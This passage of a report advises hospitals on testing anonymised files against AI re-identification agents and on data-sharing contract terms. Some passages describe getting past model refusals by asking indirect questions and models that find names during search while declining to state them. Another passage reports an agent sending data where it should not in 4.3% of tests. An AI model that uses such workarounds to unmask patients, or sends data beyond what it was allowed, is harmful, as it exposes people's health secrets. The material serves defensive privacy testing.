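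The hospital also has to check the agent's search results as well as its final answers. In *AgentDoxx*, models that declined to name someone had often already found the name while searching, and the hospital should count such cases as evidence that the agent can identify the person. For each attempt, it should record whether the agent gave the right answer, a wrong answer, a description without a name or no answer, and separately whether the right name appeared during the search.

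Refusals are also easy to get around. In one version of the attack on Anthropic's interviews, the researchers never asked who the speaker was. A model worked out what kinds of public work someone in that job would produce, picked out matching details from the transcript and searched for the work. This version produced 27 of the study's 43 matches. A test that asks only "Who is this?" could therefore pass a file just because the model refused to answer.

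Models from the same company can behave very differently. When told to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named none of the interviewees, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still named 50% of them. The hospital should therefore include at least one model that seldom refuses in its tests.

### When the attack finds nobody

Suppose the hospital tests 300 randomly chosen patients and identifies none of them. If the attack really works on a share p of patients, the chance of this result is

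chance of no successes = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p = 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the hospital therefore cannot rule out a success rate of 1%, which would mean 100 identifiable people in a file of 10,000. For n people tested, the highest rate that remains plausible is roughly 3/n:

| People tested, none identified | Success rate still plausible | Identifiable people in a file of 10,000 |
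|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The hospital can be less confident in the result if it splits its sample. With no successes among the 150 ordinary patients, the true rate could still plausibly be 2%, or about 195 of the 9,800 patients in that group.

A broken search tool would also produce 300 failures, so the hospital should include some volunteers whom the agents ought to find easily, such as doctors with detailed public profiles. If the agents miss them too, the hospital can't tell from the test whether its patients are identifiable.

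### What a test can prove

The calculation puts an upper bound only on the success rate of the attack the hospital tried. A better model, a larger budget or another data source might identify many more people in the same file. A test therefore gives a lower bound on the overall risk. If it identifies three people, at least three are identifiable.

Three re-identifications in a random sample of 300 suggest that the file contains about 100 identifiable people, so deleting those three records would leave nearly all of them in it. The hospital should change how it anonymises the whole file, for instance by removing hobbies and grouping occupations, and then test a new sample. Retesting the same people may only confirm that it has fixed the cases it already knew about.

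After even one confident identification, the hospital may also have to treat the whole file as personal data under the EDPB's guidelines.

Only the design of the release can provide an upper bound on privacy risk. Differential privacy with a small ε provides one that also covers future attacks. Testing is still useful because software errors can break the guarantee. No practical guarantee of this kind covers every person mentioned in free text, so anyone sharing free text has to rely mainly on testing and on limiting who gets the data.

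### When to test again

A test result can go out of date quickly as new models are released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. On the 143 unaltered interviews in *AgentDoxx*, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of people, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting and 86% with reasoning turned off. This comparison may overstate progress over those 15 months, because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model and GPT-5.6 Terra may be much larger.

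Four kinds of change should prompt a new test:

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model generation | A developer releases a model that is much better at web research | The agent tests, with and without search |
| New public source | An orchid society puts its old newsletters online | Tests on patients whom the source might cover |
| Leak | Hackers publish an insurer's customer records | Matching against the kind of data that leaked |
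| New recipient | The university wants to pass the file to a drug company | The whole test, using what the company has |

The hospital can imitate the insurer's leak with its own records and need not download stolen data.

Repeating the full test every ten weeks would be excessive. A reasonable compromise is to try each major new model on a small fixed group, perhaps 50 unusual patients and 50 invented ones, and to run the full test if it identifies more people than the last model did. An annual full test would catch gradual changes that the smaller tests miss.

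To compare results over time, the hospital must keep the test records, instructions and answer key. Organisations that delete the original data to make the rest more anonymous also lose the ability to check later answers. They could keep using synthetic records, or recruit volunteers before deleting anything.

The test records should stay private. If they appear online, a future agent may find the answers or learn them in training.

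### Testing without harming anyone

A successful test causes the kind of disclosure the hospital is trying to prevent, because a tester at an outside company who identifies Edith Frost also learns about her cancer. The hospital can reduce this harm by having software score the answers. The program in *AgentDoxx* ignores titles such as "Dr.", accepts common nicknames and allows for small spelling mistakes, so nobody has to read every guess. The testers should also delete names and search records once they have the scores, and must never check a match by contacting the person or their neighbours.

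Researchers who try to re-identify people in a dataset usually don't have those people's permission. Lermen and colleagues avoided unmasking truly anonymous users of Hacker News and Reddit, but they attacked Anthropic's real interviews. They defended this by pointing out that an earlier paper had already done so, which is a weak justification because they identified more people than the earlier attack did. They published no names, and ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study.

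Deciding how much to publish is also difficult. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code, exact prompts and processed data, but published the results because they believe moderately skilled attackers can already carry out the same attacks. The *AgentDoxx* researchers notified Anthropic of their matches and kept the names private, partly because a wrong match could implicate a stranger. They are also withholding their synthetic interviews because these describe real people, and they plan a controlled service where other researchers can run tests.

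Withholding these materials protects people, but it also prevents a hospital from downloading a proven test. Testing with invented people avoids much of this conflict. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* released the code for its InferLink test, which uses fictional tables, but left out the evidence trails for the AOL users it identified. A sharer can likewise publish the success rates and general method of its own tests without revealing which records or details identified people.

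### What AI developers test

Developers' safety reports are little help to data sharers, because their privacy-related results mostly describe how models behave rather than how well they can identify people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a "tracking and surveillance" test in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually asks for harmful help. Anthropic reports how often the tested model responds appropriately throughout the conversation. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5, but the test doesn't measure whether either model would have found the right person, since a model could score well by refusing a task it can do easily or badly by agreeing to one it would get wrong.

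None of the more than 100 entries in the card's table of contents refers to identifying people from anonymised data. A broader test may include a few such questions, but there is no separate result that a sharer could use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card keeps the same chapters on major risks, cyber attacks, safeguards and agents. Scores from different cards may not be comparable, since Anthropic changed its tracking and surveillance test for the earlier Sonnet 5.

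The omission probably reflects the purpose of these reports. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework behind much of the card, deals with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Identifying one patient in a hospital file is far below that level, however serious it is for the patient. The card's outside testers also worked on other problems: METR studied automated AI research, while Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan tried to get the model to help with cyber attacks.

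OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated office work, Astra sent data somewhere it should not have gone in 4.3% of tests when it had no extra instructions about when to ask for approval. That rate is useful to a company that lets an agent handle its files, but it measures leaks rather than re-identification. In another test Astra made no forbidden attacks, and OpenAI warned that this did not prove it would respect limits elsewhere. The same caution applies to a hospital that gets a zero result.

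OpenAI has also released an open-weight model that finds and removes details such as names and bank account numbers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). A data sharer could run it before a test, but the number of names it removes does not measure how easily an agent could identify people from the remaining text.

The best public measurements of identification therefore come from academic studies such as *AgentDoxx*, whose researchers want developers to test for this ability before releasing a model. To decide when to repeat its own tests, a sharer would need the following from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google:

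- recall at a stated precision for people with known identities, both with and without web search
- results from a version of the model that does not refuse
- separate results for people with a large public record and people with almost none
- the rate of wrong names for people whom nobody could find
- the same private test for every major model, so that a rise is visible

Developers could support much of this testing with methods they already use. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, and used one to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. It also gives approved biology researchers access to a less restricted model. Hospitals and statistical offices could benefit from similar access when testing their own files, because refusals would no longer hide what an attacker could do with another model.

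## What should the agreement require of the recipient?

An agreement should specify which AI tools the recipient may use on the data, how the sharer can check compliance, and what must happen if someone identifies a person by accident. A promise not to re-identify anyone doesn't cover any of these points. Even with these terms, a contract cannot make identifiable data anonymous. Most of the terms work better if the sharer also controls the computers on which the recipient works.

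### What existing rules require

American health law has a category called a limited data set, which falls between identifiable and de-identified records. To create one, a hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and medical record numbers, but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. A limited data set can therefore contain birth date, sex and ZIP code, the three details Sweeney used to identify Governor Weld. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement.

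The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires that agreement to set out the permitted uses and who may receive the data. The recipient must promise to use appropriate safeguards, report any unauthorised use it learns of, hold its agents to the same conditions, and refrain from identifying the information or contacting the people in it. If the hospital knows of a pattern of serious breaches, it must try to end them and, if that fails, stop sharing data and report the recipient to the health secretary. These provisions do not require the hospital to look for breaches, and they do not require audits, deletion or limits on AI.

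Fully de-identified records need no data use agreement under this federal rule, but California requires some contract terms. Under the California Civil Code's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2023), a contract to sell or license de-identified patient data must disclose that the data came from patients, state that re-identification is illegal, and bar the recipient from passing the data to anyone not bound by equally strict terms. These requirements apply if either party lives or does business in California. The statute also bans re-identification itself, except for purposes such as treatment, regulated research and testing.

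The European Union goes much further in its regulation on the European Health Data Space, a system for reusing medical records in research and policymaking. Researchers will apply to a public body for a permit and work on the records in a secure processing environment, a computer system that controls who enters and what they take out. They must not re-identify anyone or try to. The maximum fine is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The public body can also revoke the permit and exclude a user for up to five years. Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted* gives March 2029 as the starting date for most types of data and March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data.

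The most specific rules on AI come from organisations that lend out research data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of human genomic data, set out its rules in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). Researchers may not enter the data into public AI tools. NIH also treats any generative model trained on the data as derived from it, so researchers may share the model only with other approved users and must not keep it after the project ends. These rules are interim. Two months later, NIH issued a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), asking how to prevent leaks without discouraging innovation.

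PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data, limits how recipients may use online AI services with MIMIC, its widely used collection of hospital records. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet barred the use of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface with the data, but suggested Microsoft's Azure version of the same models with human review switched off. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) repeats the ban on sending data to third parties, forbids outside AI services from retaining any of it, and strongly recommends running models locally.

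### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can impose similar terms without the sharer's agreement. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a protective order restricts what the publishers may do with them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude those of business and education customers.

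The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their requests, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. OpenAI offered to search for these and hand over only the results. According to OpenAI, the publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' work, and wanted the whole sample for speed and their experts' convenience.

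OpenAI (2025) objected to the order, arguing that removing identifiers does not guarantee anonymity. It cited Ohm's article and the AOL release, and pointed out that the Times's own reporters had identified an AOL user. OpenAI also argued that reading millions of private conversations is an intrusion even if nobody learns whose they are, citing an appeals court that had found a protective order insufficient for thousands of wiretapped conversations.

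In December 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to reconsider her order that OpenAI produce the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given both the de-identification and the protective order. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Stein also rejected the search proposal (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), so OpenAI had to produce the whole sample.

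Wang's reasoning is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because the court knows who the publishers' lawyers are and can punish them. But the number of recipients may grow. The National Law Review (2026) counts 16 lawsuits in the combined case, and OpenAI said that other plaintiffs had asked to inspect the conversations. The recipients will also need software, because reading the sample at one minute per conversation would take one person about 167 working years. A protective order for data on this scale should therefore cover AI tools as well as people.

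The judges were deciding what evidence the publishers could obtain, so the ruling doesn't indicate whether the conversations would count as anonymous in Europe.

### How much is a contractual ban worth?

The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law, even if it is legally binding, because the parties can revise or ignore the contract. Such a ban may only complement technical measures. The ban in the European Health Data Space regulation therefore carries more weight than the same words in a private agreement.

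The board wants such measures to be "reliable, verifiable and enforceable", but does not define these words. A ban on web searches, for example, could count as reliable if the recipient's computers block the web, so that the ban works even when an analyst forgets it. It could count as verifiable if the sharer can inspect the connection logs, and enforceable if the sharer can cut off access or claim damages. A promise not to search, on its own, may be enforceable, but only if the sharer finds out about a breach.

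The opposing view is that bans deter the kind of recipient that signs agreements. A university is easy to trace, and if it deliberately identified patients, it could damage its reputation and lose research funding and access to other hospitals' data. The EDPB accepts part of this argument, since it tells sharers to consider the risks that re-identification would bring for whoever does it. The lack of publicly known cases supports this view only weakly.

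The argument is convincing for decisions that a university's management would make. It is weaker for an employee acting in secret, and it does not apply to a thief who never signed anything or to an AI agent that matches records by accident. Deterrence also depends on detection:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × penalty

A right to inspect logs may deter a recipient more than a stricter ban would. To use invented figures, if the penalty is €1 million and the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected penalty is €10,000. If good logs raise that chance to 30%, the expected penalty rises to €300,000.

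### Defining re-identification

Many of the failures described so far would not breach a ban on "attempts to re-identify". An agent may find a match that nobody asked for, or an analyst may learn something about a known person without working out which row is theirs. A better definition would be:

> "Re-identify" means to connect any part of the Data with a particular person, or to use it to deduce a fact about a particular person, by any method, intentionally or not.

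California's law offers precedents for both parts. It defines re-identification to include using software or other means that "have the effect" of associating data with a specific individual, which would cover a search agent's accidental match. The State of California's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) quotes a separate definition for consumer data, under which data is de-identified only if nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer.

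A definition this wide could forbid ordinary research, since even a general finding about a drug reveals something about the people who take it. The agreement should exclude from the definition any conclusion that would be the same without the person's record, as the EDPB's No Inference criterion does. Lawyers could still argue about individual cases, because researchers rarely repeat an analysis with one person left out.

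The agreement should require the recipient's staff to report an accidental match between a record and a person, and forbid them to use it. The match should not automatically count as a breach, because staff would then have a reason to hide it.

### Which AI tools may touch the data?

An AI tool creates two separate risks. The company that runs it may receive the data, and the tool may help someone identify the people in it. The risks depend on how the recipient sets it up:

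| Set-up | What outsiders receive | Can the model look people up? |
|---|---|---|
| Local model without web access | Nothing | No, but it may recognise people from its training |
| Local model with web search | Search queries, which may contain a patient's details | Yes |
| Hosted model that retains nothing | Every text, for as long as processing takes | Only if web search is on |
| Public chatbot | Every text, which the company may keep | Usually |

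For most sensitive text, the agreement should allow only the first:

> The Recipient shall process the Data only with the AI systems listed in Schedule 2, on computers that it controls and that have no access to the web.

The agreement can also require every prompt to include an instruction to protect privacy. In tests by Ko, Jeong and colleagues, such an instruction greatly reduced unrequested matches.

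The list of permitted tools will need frequent updates, since companies add AI features to office software that staff already use. An analyst can also paste a note into a chatbot on a personal phone. In the *AgentDoxx* tests, even a local model without web access identified some well-known people.

### Logs and audits

A sharer that receives no information about how the recipient uses the data has to take every other promise on trust. The agreement could therefore include:

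> The Recipient shall log every prompt, search query and AI output that involves the Data, keep the logs for two years, and let the Sharer inspect them on ten days' notice.

The European regulation requires logs showing who did what in the secure environment, and users' access logs must be kept for at least a year. California's consumer privacy law has a useful model for audits, although it covers contractors that handle identifiable data. Their contracts must let the business monitor them, subject to the contractor's agreement, through measures such as automated scans and yearly audits.

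Burkin's study of software for cleaning hospital notes shows how logs can help an honest researcher check whether an AI assistant has seen restricted text. The assistant wrote much of the code, but Burkin gave it only counts and rates from the tests, not text from the restricted notes. At the time, this separation depended on instructions to the assistant and on how the testing tool worked. Burkin later checked the session logs, found no text from the notes, and blocked the assistant's access to the data.

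Logs may also contain names that an agent found but never reported, so the recipient should store the logs separately and let only a few people read them. Logs record only what happens on monitored computers, and someone determined to identify patients would use an unmonitored one.

### Passing the data on

The term on onward transfer affects the legal status of the data as well as its safety, because the EDPB takes likely later recipients into account. A credible ban on onward transfer can therefore help the data stay legally anonymous for the university.

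> The Recipient shall not give anyone else the Data, or anything from which they could recover it, without the Sharer's written consent.

The second part covers embeddings, detailed summaries and trained models. HIPAA and California both allow some onward transfer if the next recipient accepts the same conditions. But the hospital may have no contract with that recipient, so if a drug company misuses records it got from the university, the hospital may have to rely on the university to act.

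A promise of confidentiality doesn't override a court order. The terms that HIPAA and California require both make an exception for disclosures required by law. OpenAI's users had no say in the transfer of their conversations. The agreement should therefore require the recipient to tell the sharer about a court's demand before complying, if the law permits, so that the sharer can object. The European regulation has a similar rule for demands from authorities outside the EU.

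### Testing again after the transfer

The agreement needs to specify who repeats the tests and what happens if the file later fails one.

> The Sharer shall repeat the test in Schedule 3 every year and after any event listed there. The Recipient shall stop using the affected records within two days of learning that the test has identified someone.

The events would be those discussed earlier, such as a major new model or a relevant leak.

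A badly written ban on re-identification could make these tests a breach of contract. California's exception is a good model. The data holder must expressly hire the tester to attempt re-identification, and their contract must ban every other use of the results. The tester must return or destroy the re-identified information at the end. The European ban on re-identification by permit holders has no such exception, so a researcher with a permit should leave the testing to the hospital or the public body that manages access.

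The sharer should usually run the test, because the recipient wants to keep the data and so has an interest in a good result. But testing costs money, and a hospital that shares data with forty universities may not keep up. If all forty have the same file, the hospital can save work by testing it against only the most capable university.

### Reporting an identification

HIPAA's agreement requires the recipient to report a use or disclosure that the agreement does not allow. If an analyst recognises a neighbour while doing permitted research, it is unclear whether that counts. A separate term removes the doubt:

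> Anyone who learns whom a record describes shall stop work on that record, tell nobody the person's name, and report the record's code to the Sharer within 24 hours.

The report should point to the record without repeating the name, because repeating it would spread the information further. Similarly, under PhysioNet's agreement, users email the location of the information to a dedicated address.

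After a report, the hospital can correct the file and warn other recipients. It may also have to treat the incident as a data breach under the GDPR if people have become identifiable because secret information leaked.

The obvious weakness is that the sharer depends on the person who made the discovery to report it. Recipients will report more if they are penalised less when they do. When European authorities set fines under the health data regulation, they must consider whether a breach was intentional and whether the user reported it. A contract can go further and promise no penalty for an accident that the recipient reports on time.

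Sometimes a researcher has a good reason to want a patient identified, for example after finding signs of an untreated disease. Under the European regulation, the researcher tells the public body that manages access, which tells the hospital, and the hospital can inform the patient or their doctor. The researcher does not need to know the patient's name. Private agreements could include the same procedure.

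### Deleting the data and what came from it

HIPAA's required terms would let a recipient keep a limited data set indefinitely. The European regulation limits permits to ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more, and requires deletion from the secure environment within six months of expiry. A private agreement should also cover what the recipient has made from the data:

> Within 30 days after the project ends, the Recipient shall delete the Data and every copy, embedding and model made from it, and confirm this in writing.

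NIH's interim rule is a precedent for including models in the deletion requirement. The rule is strict, since a model may have taken years to develop and may reveal little about any one person. A reasonable compromise is to let the recipient keep a model that passes an agreed test for traces of its training texts.

Deletion also makes it harder for other scientists to check the results. The European regulation lets the public body store the formula for creating a dataset, so someone could later rebuild the dataset from the original records.

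The sharer can rarely prove that a recipient has deleted everything. Backups survive, and a departing employee may have a copy. For this reason, users' obligations under PhysioNet's agreement continue after it ends. Sharers should make the ban on re-identification continue too.

### Who pays?

Without a penalty, the recipient may bear none of the cost of its mistakes. A simple term would be:

> The Recipient shall compensate any person harmed by its breach of this agreement, and that person may enforce this promise directly.

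The second half matters because patients do not sign data-sharing agreements. If the university pays damages only to the hospital, Edith Frost may get nothing, although she is the one whose cancer became known. Whether she can enforce someone else's contract depends on local law. She would also have to find out about the breach and prove where the information came from, which may be impossible if it was also available elsewhere.

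A start-up could also go bankrupt before paying what it owes, so the sharer might require it to carry insurance. Some recipients may be exempt from fines, because the European regulation lets each country decide whether public bodies can be fined at all, and many universities and hospitals are public.

Losing access is often a more credible threat than damages. A sharer can withdraw access quickly, without proving how much harm a breach caused, and the loss matters most to institutions that depend on shared data.

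### Open release, licensed copy or secure environment

How much these terms achieve depends on how the sharer provides the data:

| Term | Open release | Licensed copy | Sharer's secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on re-identification | No contract with whoever downloads the data | Binds the recipient | Binds the recipient, and the sharer can watch for breaches |
| AI tools and web search | No control | The recipient promises | The sharer installs the tools and blocks the web |
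| Logs and audit | None | The recipient keeps the logs | The sharer keeps the logs |
| Onward transfer | Anyone may copy the data | The recipient promises | The sharer checks every download |
| Retesting | Can warn people, but cannot recall the data | The recipient must stop when told | The sharer can remove records at once |
| Deletion | Impossible | The recipient confirms it | The sharer does it |
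| Liability | Hard to find who is responsible | Depends on discovering a breach | Logs provide evidence |

A website can display conditions next to an open download, but the sharer usually doesn't know who has the file and can't enforce the conditions. An open release therefore has to be safe without any contract. Interviews and clinical notes rarely meet that standard, though differentially private aggregates with a small ε may.

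A licensed copy suits data that has passed a demanding test and a recipient with a good record. Its main weakness is that most of the terms are promises about what happens on computers the sharer cannot inspect.

The secure environment enforces many of those promises with technical controls, as the EDPB wants. In the European system, only people named in the permit may enter, and they may download only non-personal data, and only after a review. Researchers who need only statistics can ask the public body for anonymised figures without seeing the records.

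This protection is slower and less convenient. After a permit is granted, a hospital normally has up to three months to supply the data, and the public body has another two to make it available. Secure environments also have weaknesses. An analyst can remember "judges at national orchid shows" and search for it at home. A trained model is harder to check for personal data than a table of averages, because the data is spread across the model's parameters. The EDPB warns that someone may be able to extract information about a particular person by prompting such a model.

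### A hospital and an AI company

Suppose an AI company asks the hospital for 150,000 nursing notes on 10,000 patients so it can build a tool that drafts discharge letters.

The hospital should first ask whether the company wants to use the notes for its own purposes. If the company works only on the hospital's instructions, it is a processor under European law and the notes it holds are personal data. If it also wants to improve its own products, whether the notes are personal data would depend on the company's means of identifying patients. A company with capable models and a large collection of web text has better means than almost any other recipient, so the hospital should treat the notes as personal data in both cases.

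In the United States, a company that handles identifiable records on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and needs a business associate contract. HHS confirms that the hospital can combine this contract with a data use agreement, so that the company can both prepare a limited data set for the hospital and receive it. If the company wants the data for its own product, the hospital has to show that the purpose counts as research, public health or health care operations. HIPAA's clause on breaking a data use agreement applies only to recipients that the Privacy Rule already covers, such as other hospitals and insurers. An AI company that is only a recipient may fall outside it, which makes the contract's own penalties more important.

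The hospital should then clean the notes on its own computers. Burkin's local model took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note, so 150,000 notes would take about 17 hours. The software also returns nothing if one of its detectors fails, which prevents the release of partly cleaned notes. But in Burkin's test on 1,307 nursing notes, the most thorough version missed ten identifiers. At that rate, about 1,150 would remain in the hospital's notes. Few of these would identify a patient on their own, but the company's engineers would probably come across some that did. The hospital also has to look for unusual details such as Frost's orchids, which this kind of software is not designed to find.

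The best arrangement is to bring the company's model to the notes. The engineers train it in the hospital's secure environment, and no notes leave. The main terms would be:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train and test the letter-drafting tool, and nothing else |
| People | Only engineers named in the agreement may enter |
| AI tools | The company's model and an approved coding assistant, both running locally without web access |
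| Logs | The hospital keeps them and reviews a sample every month |
| Accidental identification | The engineer reports the record's code within 24 hours, without penalty |
| The trained model | It stays in the environment until it passes a test for traces of patients' notes |
| Court demands | The company tells the hospital before it complies, if the law permits |
| Sale or bankruptcy of the company | Access ends until the hospital approves the new owner |
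| End of the project | The hospital deletes the working files, and the company deletes any model that failed the test |

Coding assistants are easy to overlook. Engineers may give an assistant access to a folder of notes just to fix a program, and if it runs on another company's servers, the notes go there too. The term covering sale or bankruptcy matters because a buyer may want the recipient mainly for its data.

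The hardest decision is whether to let the company release the trained model. Other hospitals would use it, and some of their staff might try to make it repeat the notes it was trained on. The hospital could require differentially private training, which would limit this risk but might produce worse letters. If the company does not accept that, the hospital could keep the model for its own use and let the company sell a version trained on synthetic notes.

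The company may reply that its model is too valuable to install on a hospital's computers. In that case, it can develop the tool on synthetic notes and bring only the finished version to the hospital to test on real ones. If the company insists on a copy of the real notes, the hospital should send far fewer, leave out patients with unusual details, and allow only the uses in the table. The hospital should refuse any request to keep the notes for future models, since neither side can test or limit a use that the company has not yet described.
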